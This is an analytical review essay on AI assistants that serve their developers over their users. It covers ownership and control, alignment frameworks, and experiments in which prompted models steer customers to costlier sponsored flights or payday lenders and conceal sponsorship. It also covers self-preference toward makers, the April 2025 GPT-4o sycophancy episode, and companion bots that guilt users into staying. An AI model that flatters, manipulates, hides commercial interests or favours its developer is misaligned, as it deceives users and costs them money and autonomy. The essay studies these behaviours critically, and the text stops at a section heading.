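# AI assistants that serve their developers over their users: commercial conflicts of interest

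## When does an assistant serve its developer at its user's expense?

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers questions and carries out tasks that users give it in ordinary language. People use assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot to draft letters, compare products, plan trips and talk through personal problems. The companies that build these assistants offer them as help for the user, but they also want revenue, and often users' attention and data. This gives them a conflict of interest, which exists when a person or company trusted to act for someone else has an interest of its own that could bias its judgment, whether or not harm follows.

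Three claims need separate evidence: that a company would profit if its assistant favoured it, that someone can make a model act in the company's interest, and that the assistant on sale does so. It is easy to mistake the first for the third. A more basic question is how much a company may gain from its assistant before it wrongs the user.

### Who controls an assistant

The *developer* is the company or other body that trains an assistant and controls how it behaves. A *deployer* is a business that runs an assistant on its own service, often using a model that another company developed. For example, a travel site might run a chatbot on its booking page. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report mostly by Google researchers, defines an assistant by its function, which is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf and in line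 with the user's expectations. Function here means what the designers intend the system to do, so an assistant that fails its user is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one.

A developer shapes an assistant's behaviour first through training. The underlying model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. To turn it into an assistant, the developer then trains it further on examples of good conversations. Alternatively, the developer has people rate the model's answers, trains a second model (a "reward model") to predict those ratings, and adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. Somebody has to decide what earns a high score. If the guide for raters favoured answers that mention the company's own products, training would push the assistant to mention them, even though its code would contain no instruction to do so.

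A developer or deployer can steer a model more cheaply with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This requires no retraining, and the user usually can't see the instructions. Companies also rank the instructions a model receives. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rulebook for its models, describes a "chain of command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, from "developers" (its word for deployers, the businesses that build on its models) and from users. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the order is platform, developer, user, and whoever sits at platform level can change the other rules. OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The user therefore ranks below both OpenAI and the deployer, and relies on a promise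 that OpenAI could change.

Memory, data sources and the interface are easier to overlook. The company decides what the assistant stores about a user and which outside databases it can search. If a hotel is missing from the database, the assistant won't suggest it, even if the model is unbiased. The company also decides what the screen shows first and what gets a label. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) stresses that this control continues after release. Developers can revise an assistant's persona, memory and engagement settings, while users cannot inspect the training data or the tests behind a change. When one company trains the model and another runs it, Lange holds each responsible for what it controls.

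### Four parties instead of two

Researchers often treat alignment, the project of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values, as a matter between an agent and one person or group. In the alignment chapter of the Google report, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling object that this leaves out the developer. An assistant that pushes the wrong product may be working exactly as its developer built it to, but a two-party account makes it look faulty.

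Gabriel and Keeling therefore count four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. (Their word for the relationship is "tetradic".) An assistant is misaligned, on this four-party account, if it disproportionately favours

- the assistant over the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve its own goals;
- the assistant over society, for example if that manipulation spreads misinformation;
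- the user over society, for example by letting the user dominate other people;
- the developer over the user, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals;
- the developer over society, for example by creating undue risk or undermining valuable institutions;
- society over the user, for example by unduly limiting the user's freedom for the sake of national security.

An assistant can also cause harm that benefits no one. It may malfunction in a way that hurts the user, or it may treat people unfairly without anyone gaining from it.

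An assistant may favour its developer over its user for reasons other than money. States, research groups and lone programmers also develop AI, and may want to advance a national priority, an ideology or a reputation. For companies, Gabriel and Keeling expect commercial goals to push the technology towards systems that keep users engaged or dependent, or that extract information for other purposes. A user could hardly tell such a system from an assistant that pursues its own ends, because the same pushy recommendation might come from a goal the model picked up by accident in training or from one the company put there. The source matters for fixing the problem, because the company's engineers will want to repair an accident but have no such reason to repair a feature that earns money.

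The six pairings deliberately leave out the assistant that favors its user at its developer's expense. Suppose strong privacy protections please users but deprive the developer of data it needs to stay in business. Gabriel and Keeling do not count this as a moral failure, and say the system might be "value-aligned but not commercially viable". This implies that if the market removes assistants that cost their developers too much, some of them will be aligned.

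### Why misalignment is the default

Gabriel and Keeling expect misalignment unless there is significant effort, beyond good intentions, to prevent it. Two of their four reasons directly concern the developer's commercial position.

One risk is that companies will over-optimise for what users prefer. An assistant can win customers by being likeable while falling well short of what would be good for them or for society. Users' preferences may rest on false information, be harmful, or reflect what they have learned to put up with. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users because raters rewarded such answers, is a closely related problem. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and task completion show whether a system meets the deployer's goals, but not whether it meets the user's.

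The other commercial reason is that a developer gains when users find it hard to switch to a rival's assistant, so it has a motive to make them dependent on its own. Gabriel and Keeling's remaining reasons relate more to society. Developers may favor users over non-users when the resulting harm is spread thinly, and they may neglect local values and the needs of particular groups.

This is a forecast based on incentives, made in 2024, when the products were new. It does not show that any given assistant misbehaves, and the incentives are mixed, since developers will often gain by serving users' short-term needs, as Gabriel and Keeling grant. But the argument does support shifting the burden of proof. A company with an ongoing reason to bias its product in its own favor should have to show how it avoids doing so.

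### How much is disproportionate?

Everything in the list depends on the word "disproportionately". A developer that charges for a useful service profits from its users, but that isn't misalignment under the four-party account. Lange says explicitly that developers may run profitable businesses and weigh commercial factors. The problem arises when the developer's gain comes at the user's expense and is out of proportion to what the developer can fairly claim.

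Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for the cheapest quiet room near the station in Lyon on Friday. Two hotels fit equally well, but only one pays the assistant's developer 10% of every booking. If the assistant proposes that hotel, it is making a sponsored recommendation, which is advice to choose a product whose seller pays the company running the assistant.

In the first version, both rooms cost €150, and the assistant proposes the hotel that pays a commission and mentions the €15 fee. The traveller gets what they asked for at the lowest price on offer. The developer earns more than it otherwise would, but not at this user's expense. If most assistants broke ties this way, hotels would have to pay to be visible and could raise their prices to cover it, and the problem would then be between the developer and society.

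Now suppose the hotel that pays commission charges €170 and the other charges €150. The assistant still proposes the more expensive room and still mentions the commission, now €17. This case is harder, because much depends on what the assistant discloses. A traveller who learns only that the developer earns a commission has reason to be suspicious but does not know that a cheaper room exists. Gabriel and Keeling hold that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits them, when they ask for it, in the way they expect. Disclosing only the commission changes what the traveller expects but does not give them the cheap room they asked for. If the assistant instead shows both rooms with their prices and labels the sponsored one, a traveller who picks the €170 room has made an informed choice, and it is hard to see anything wrong with that.

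In the last version, the assistant proposes the €170 room and mentions neither the commission nor the alternative. The traveller loses €20 so that the developer can gain €17, and has no way of finding out. This is a plain case of favouring the developer over the user.

All three versions involve a conflict of interest, since the developer's income depends on the answer each time. That conflict matters more on Lange's view than on the four-party account. Lange argues that developers owe users a fiduciary duty, which is the duty of someone with discretion over another's interests to put those interests first. A trustee who puts trust money into a venture she personally profits from does wrong even if the venture succeeds, and Lange applies the same standard to developers.

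### Is the standard too vague to apply?

Proportionality is enough to clearly decide the first and last versions of the hotel case, but not the middle one, which is probably the version that companies would argue about. Gabriel and Keeling accept that intuition cannot settle every case. Where it can't, they think the threshold should come from principles that a society reaches through a fair public process. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, had already argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and that this doesn't require first identifying the true moral principles.

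One way to answer this is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* takes up Gabriel's proposal to choose principles for AI this way. Someone who did not know whether they would be the traveller, the hotelier or a shareholder in the developer would plausibly allow labelled commissions, because somebody has to pay for the assistant, but forbid hidden ones. They might well let the assistant recommend the €170 room only if the €150 room appeared beside it. Another way is to use the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting each claim in proportion to its strength, which *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies to algorithms. The developer has a strong claim to some payment for a useful service, but a weak claim to collect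 it by misdirecting a person who asked for the cheapest room.

So the idea has more content than the objection allows, but it is hard to apply. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* observes that even with an agreed list of principles, it is often unclear whether a system has upheld one or what to do when two conflict. Currently, the people who rate answers during training settle such conflicts case by case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares these raters to judges and warns that their discretion goes largely unexamined. Gabriel and Keeling note that developers also often choose the principles in private. Under those conditions a vague standard favours the developer, because the company decides the meaning of a standard that should limit its own share.

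One response is to focus less on perfecting the principles and more on who is accountable for applying them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* takes as its model officials and regulated firms, whose contested decisions people can accept if elected bodies oversee the rules and the decision-makers can give reasons that others may challenge. In the hotel example, a public rule could set out when the assistant must show a cheaper equivalent, and the traveller could ask why it chose as it did.

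The report's lead authors worked for Google, Gabriel and Arianna Manzini at Google DeepMind and Keeling at Google Research, so employees of a developer wrote the standard for judging developers. Their argument is unflattering to their employer, since it predicts that companies like Google will drift out of alignment unless they make an effort. But it doesn't specify how much commission, advertising or data collection would be too much.

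### What if the service is free?

A company might reply that the €20 is a fair price. Commissions and advertising pay for a free assistant, which many people would rather have than a subscription. Gabriel and Keeling ask in a footnote how to encourage the development of assistants that are aligned but unprofitable, to avoid a costly market failure.

Suppose the alternative is a subscription at €100 a year with no sponsored recommendations. A traveller who uses the free version to book three times a year and overpays by €20 each time spends €60 extra, which is €40 less than the subscription. Someone who books ten times overpays by €200 and would have saved €100 by subscribing. The free version therefore leaves only some users better off, and they need to know about the surcharge to tell whether they are among them. This is why the objection works quite well for disclosed commissions but badly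 for hidden ones.

Whether an assistant serves its developer at the user's expense also depends on what it is compared with. Even the traveller in the hidden version may be better off than with no assistant, if the search would have taken an hour, but they are €20 worse off than with the assistant the same developer could have offered. Gabriel and Keeling do not say which comparison to use, and a company can make almost any practice look generous by choosing a low baseline. The second comparison seems better for something people rely on to act for them, since a client would not excuse an agent's secret mark-up because doing the job alone would have cost more.

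### Helpful, honest and harmless

Many developers already held that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Askell and colleagues proposed this standard in 2021, and *Helpful, harmless, honest?* quotes them as saying they chose the three words partly because they are "simple and memorable". Gabriel and Keeling say the framework has worked well for chatbots but argue that it is inadequate for more capable assistants, because it covers too few of the harms a system can cause when it acts as well as talks. They add that it asks the assistant to promote people's interests without defining them, so it gives no guidance when what someone wants conflicts with their long-term health. They also say it offers little help when benefiting one person harms another, where people may have rights that no one should trade away, and that it mostly treats honesty as a means to other goods, leaving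 little room for truth or justice as values in themselves.

The hotel case shows another gap in this framework. In the hidden version, the assistant is helpful because it finds a suitable room and books it. It says nothing false, and the framework treats honesty mainly as answering people's questions accurately; the traveller never asked about commission. A €20 overpayment is also not the kind of offence or danger that the harmlessness rule was meant to prevent. A strict reader could fail the assistant on helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, but a developer could pass it on all three without much difficulty.

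Gabriel and Keeling's journal article "A matter of principle?", which PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* profile lists in *Philosophical Studies* for 2025, mainly differs from the 2024 chapter in making fair process central. The chapter used fair process to explain how to settle what counts as proportionate. In the later account, which Gabriel (2025) presented in an Oxford talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, an AI system should align with the principles that a fair process produces. Gabriel also criticised rival standards more sharply, arguing that following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless are both incomplete, and that both have the wrong kind of justification because neither takes seriously the need to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects. For the traveller, the test becomes whether the developer could defend its commission to them under rules that they had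 a fair part in making. Lange reports that the article labels serving the developer over the user "Type 4 misalignment" and notes that standard framings of the alignment problem have tended to leave it out.

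## Do assistants steer users towards products that pay the company?

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the hotel case, but with flights. They wrote a system prompt that made each of 23 language models a travel assistant on a booking website and named three sponsoring airlines. In one version, they asked the assistant to "try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners", and in another they told it that company guidelines recommended favouring them. A simulated customer then asked to fly to Mumbai that day, and the model had to suggest one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $699.

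Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, did so in 83% of trials, and rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that suggested it least often, although the text and appendix of the paper's April version give different rates.

Models also suggested the sponsored flight more often to richer customers. The rate was 64.1% for customers with well-paid jobs, such as neurosurgeons, and 48.6% for customers such as warehouse workers. Asking a model to reason first lowered the rate by about 9 percentage points for poorer customers and raised it by about 17 for richer ones. Part of the gap may come from the reason for the trip, because the richer customers were flying to concerts, holidays and a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had family emergencies or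 trouble with a landlord.

### Does the model weigh the money?

In another test, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the models how much money the customer had and what commission the site would earn (1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price). They then fitted a standard economic model of choice to the answers.

In this model, a customer with wealth *w* who buys a ticket at price *c* gets a utility of *V* − *c*/*w*, where *V* is the value of the trip. Dividing by *w* reflects the idea that a given price hurts less the richer you are. The company gets *B* + *rc*, where *B* is its basic profit on a sale and *r* its commission rate. The assistant acts as if it added the two together, with a weight β on the user's utility and γ on the company's. Wu and colleagues assume that *V* and *B* are the same for both flights, so these cancel out, and the probability of recommending the sponsored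 flight is

σ(α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ)

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight and *c*ₙ is the price of its rival. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and α measures how much the model favours the sponsored flight regardless of wealth and commission.

Suppose the sponsored ticket costs $1,350 and the alternative costs $600. The extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but under 0.4% for someone with $200,000. If β is positive, the price difference should count against the sponsored ticket 40 times as much for the poorer customer. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% increases the site's income from a sponsored sale from $13.50 to $270, so an assistant that weighed the site's profit should promote the sponsored ticket more strongly at the higher commission.

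Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but few responded consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time, so a higher commission could hardly increase how often they did. Still, the models seem to have mostly followed an instruction to favour sponsors rather than worked out what would earn the site the most.

The models' sensitivity to customers' wealth did not reliably protect those who were short of money. When a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still suggested the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 82.3% of the time.

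### What the assistant leaves out

In another experiment the customer named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative almost every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 94% of trials when it reasoned first. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the rate is 28% to 50% in the paper's text but 56% to 90% in its table. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and the models usually gave the sponsored flight's price. But when the models raised that flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted, yet it left out the sponsorship nearly every time. The prompt neither required nor forbade disclosure, so these results show roughly what happens when a deployer gives no instruction about it.

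The harshest test involved payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The system prompt listed two of them as sponsors and included an instruction to promote them "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit". Users then described money problems, such as being short on rent or unable to pay for a brother's insulin. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so at most 1% of the time.

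Models that avoided promoting sponsors in one setting did promote them in another. When the sponsors were harmless homework services and the user brought a maths problem, every model solved the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini never mentioned a sponsor in these answers, though they had promoted a predatory one in another setting. Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned a homework service in 25% of its answers.

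Wu and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by adding a sentence to the flight prompt that told the assistant to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though for many the rate stayed well above zero. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, with rates that often exceeded 90%. The ranking of instructions described earlier can't resolve this conflict, because both instructions came from the deployer. A deployer who wants both sponsorship and fair advice would have to test the two instructions together on its chosen model.

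### How well does the result hold up?

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53.0%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers.

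Maier and colleagues varied wealth and commission only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed the rate by up to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by at most 7. Most of the change with wealth came between $500 and $5,000, where the rate rose from 15% to 71% at a 1% commission. A customer with $500 can't buy the more expensive ticket and one with $5,000 can, so the model may have been ruling out impossible sales more than weighing how much the price would burden the customer.

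They also present their estimate of α for this model, 0.81, as a close match to the original 0.86, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. Wu and colleagues' values look like probabilities, since Claude 4.5 Opus, which never recommended the sponsored flight in that test, has a value of 0.00. The replication's 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 69%. The replication therefore found the same pattern, but its baseline is probably lower than the original.

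A bigger worry is the judge, a separate language model that reads each answer and classifies its recommendation. On the same 1,000 replies, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o as judge, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. Concealment is even harder to measure, since GPT-4o found hidden sponsorship in 33% of the replies and gpt-oss-120b in only 5%. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for their 65% concealment rate, so I put much less weight on it than on the finding that models comply.

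The replication's payday-loan figures may be too high. Maier and colleagues reported that the open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies and the OpenAI models in all 200, but they counted promotions by searching for keywords, including "payday loan", so a reply that warned the user against payday loans would also count. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, but even if all 30 had been counted correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%.

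### Can users protect themselves?

Maier and colleagues also tried four short additions to the customer's message. The most effective asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The results were nearly the same whichever judge was used. By comparison, telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer had lowered its rate only from 45% to 26%.

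The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the request also told the model to choose on price. Another of the four additions, which asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and no table, cut the rate on the open models to 2.4%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from stating a clear criterion, which is easier for a flight than for a mattress or a pension. This approach also works only if the assistant can find the cheaper option, as it could here.

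### Does steering change what people choose?

A recommendation does no harm to a user who ignores it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow recommendations. In the study, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

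| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants who used the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias.

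Moving from search to chat did not by itself significantly change how often people chose sponsored books. That rate jumped when the researchers told the model to persuade. The chatbots rarely made things up, but they wrote at length about sponsored books and described the others flatly or with caveats. Criticizing the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored book did.

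Labels brought a fall of 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels may still help, because the margin of error leaves room for a fall of about 12 points. The people who saw labels also took part about two weeks after those who didn't. But the data do rule out labels bringing choices back to the level of the search page.

It is less clear whether the steered readers lost anything. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept their book about as often as the others. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of the persuaded groups, on balance, changed their minds. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. A model therefore has little reason to refuse to promote them, which may explain why Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between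 models, even though Claude Opus 4.5 had been so restrained with payday loans.

### Who gave the instruction?

In all three studies, the researchers wrote a prompt telling the model to promote something. In the flight experiments they posed as a booking site, so the commission would go to a deployer rather than to the company that trained the model. The studies show that models follow commercial prompts, that such prompts are easy to write and that people follow the resulting advice, but they do not show that OpenAI, Google or any other developer biases the ordinary answers of its own assistant. The models date from before the summer of 2026, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

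### Do models favour their own maker unprompted?

A model might favour its developer even without a commercial prompt. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Value Leakage* by changing only the company named in a question. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

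Another user was weighing an interesting job against a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a well-known paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs, compared with 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Just over half of its answers about an Anthropic offer mentioned a possible conflict of interest. Most other models almost never mentioned one.

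OpenAI's models were not always neutral. The researchers gave coding agents several answers, all written by one model but randomly labelled with model names, and asked them to pick the best. OpenAI's Codex preferred answers labelled GPT-4o on one of two datasets, while Claude Code preferred answers labelled Claude 3 Opus on both.

Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They developed most of the tests on Claude, so Claude is likely to look worse, and many of the biases are small. A neutral score may also mean only that a model has no preference for its maker, not that it would keep such a preference out of its answers if it had one.

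Assistants may prefer their developers' products simply because they have been told which model they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair positive and negative words with the names of rival models. On its public website, GPT-4o overwhelmingly paired the positive words with GPT. The preference vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where no system prompt told the model which one it was. When they told it that it was Gemini, it preferred Gemini. Pairing words is very different from giving advice, but the researchers report similar effects when models assessed job candidates and technology proposals. If the same mechanism explains the investment and career answers, a developer could create the bias just by telling its assistant its name and who developed it. The user gets slanted advice whether or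 not the developer intended it, and neither study gives evidence of intent.

### What is known about live products?

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, to logged-in adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by August 11 it had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI matches ads to the conversation, labels them, keeps them visually separate and says they do not influence answers.

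OpenAI first kept ChatGPT ads away from health topics, but by August it allowed some health and finance ads. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four rule changes since March. Google separates ads from answers less than OpenAI does. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, inside the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results.

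How often users see ads depends heavily on the topic. Rijo (2026), in *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries*, reports that the marketing firm Adthena found ads on 4.47% of US queries. A month later, Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*, reported ads in 47% of US desktop users' conversations about video games.

The most substantial independent evidence is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. Three of them later presented it for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the audit used 91 simulated accounts, representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups, to run more than 127,000 conversations from 335 prompts. These produced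 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three ads per 100 conversations. Accounts representing people on lower incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. In the flight experiments, richer customers were steered more, but those experiments measured a model's recommendations rather than who saw ads.

Counting the ads below an answer cannot show whether advertising has changed the answer. Users can't check either, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *OpenAI's New Business Model*. Advertising also doesn't necessarily cause a noticeable drop in quality. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) prompted models to work ads into their replies and found that performance on some benchmarks fell by only about 2%.

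## Are assistants tuned to hold attention and collect data?

A company that puts ads below an assistant's answers can show more ads to people who chat longer, and a company that sells subscriptions earns more from people who stay subscribed. Both have reason to watch engagement metrics, which measure how much or how often people use a product. But the way developers train an assistant can also make it hard to stop using, even if nobody intended that.

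### Flattery without a motive

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan to quit their job and open a café where rent would take half of the expected sales. The assistant could point out how high the rent is, or it could praise the user's courage and offer to help with the menu.

The developer collects ratings of many such answers. Praise is pleasant to read and checking the rent takes effort, so some raters prefer the second answer. The reward model learns this preference and scores agreeable answers slightly higher, and over many rounds of training the assistant becomes habitually agreeable. This can happen even if nobody profits from the flattery, so Lange treats this source of sycophancy as independent of how the developer makes money.

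A retention target adds a commercial incentive for flattery. The developer might give two versions of the assistant to random groups of users and release the one that keeps more users active after a month. If people return more often to the version that praises their plans, the developer would release it even if every rater marked it down. Lange also says that an assistant built for engagement may, over time, shift what users want towards things it can easily supply.

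Lange sorts the signals that a developer can optimise by how they relate to the user's interests:

- Signals that track user benefit create no conflict. For the café owner, one might be whether they were better off a year later.
- Satisfaction scores, such as a thumbs-up, track benefit imperfectly. Relying on them is at first a failure of competence. It becomes a failure of loyalty if the developer knows the score misleads and leaves it alone because a fix would cost engagement.
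- Metrics tied to retention or revenue carry the conflict of interest itself, because the developer is then judging answers partly by what it earns from them.

A developer gets a thumbs-up within seconds and for free, but the café's accounts aren't available for a year, and the developer may never see them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

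OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

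Some made-up numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' clicks score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The order flips once clicks count for more than a third of the total, and someone monitoring either signal separately could not predict the change.

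The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked it. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later said the release was the wrong call and that it was adding such a test.

The episode looks much more like a side effect of training than a plan. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In Lange's terms, the clicks were a satisfaction score. OpenAI corrected the problem within days of release. However, it says its user trials also measure "usage patterns" and doesn't say how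 much these counted in the decision to launch, so it is unclear whether higher engagement contributed to that decision.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most of them earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or ads. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. They ran 200 conversations on each app. After four exchanges, the user said a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

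On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a goodbye tried to keep the user from leaving, for instance through guilt or by hinting at something still to come. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. No replies did so on the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing. GPT-4o played the user throughout, although the paper's abstract describes "real farewells". In records of real conversations, people said goodbye in 11.5% of chats on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Goodbyes were more common in long chats, so these tactics would mostly reach the heaviest users.

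The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the farewell | Further messages (average) | Further seconds (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
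| Says it has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The teaser drew more than 15 times as many messages as the polite goodbye, although the figure in the abstract is "up to 14×". The ratio is high partly because people who got the polite goodbye wrote almost nothing. The teaser kept people in the chat 82 seconds longer than the polite goodbye did.

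Curiosity explained why people stayed after the teaser, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message. Many participants were being polite, and in three quarters of the conversations the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

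The audit shows what these apps did to test users, but not who intended it. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and on three of the apps the researchers talked to popular characters. A clingy response to a goodbye on those apps might come from a character's author or from fiction in the training data. That explanation fits Replika less well, since it presents a single companion. Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't try to keep users from leaving.

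In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to speak badly of it. The commercial incentive to use them therefore depends on whether a company measures retention over a session or a year, because they increase minutes per session but might reduce the number of customers who stay for a year.

### Friendliness in general-purpose models

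*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose models for similar behaviour, sending each one 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative replies and using three language models as judges. The judges found "user retention" in an average of 77% of replies to the prompts that tested for it, from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Brand bias, making the model's own company or products look better than rivals, averaged 29%, with GPT-4 highest at 64%. Sycophancy was the rarest of the six behaviours tested, at 13%.

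For their retention figure, Kran and colleagues counted replies that tried to create a sense of friendship. They did not measure whether users stayed longer or came back. Much of this friendliness probably doesn't come from commercial motives. Mistral 7B scored 93%, yet anyone can download that model and run it on their own computer, where its developer gains nothing from a longer chat.

Developers benefit more obviously from brand bias, but the test records only what models wrote. The abstract's claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products goes beyond that evidence. The Gemini judge also rated its own family's brand bias more leniently than the other two judges did, so the judging was not fully neutral. The researchers could not test the private system prompts that companies add to their products, and all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so I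 would not read the rates as a description of today's assistants.

### What the states allege

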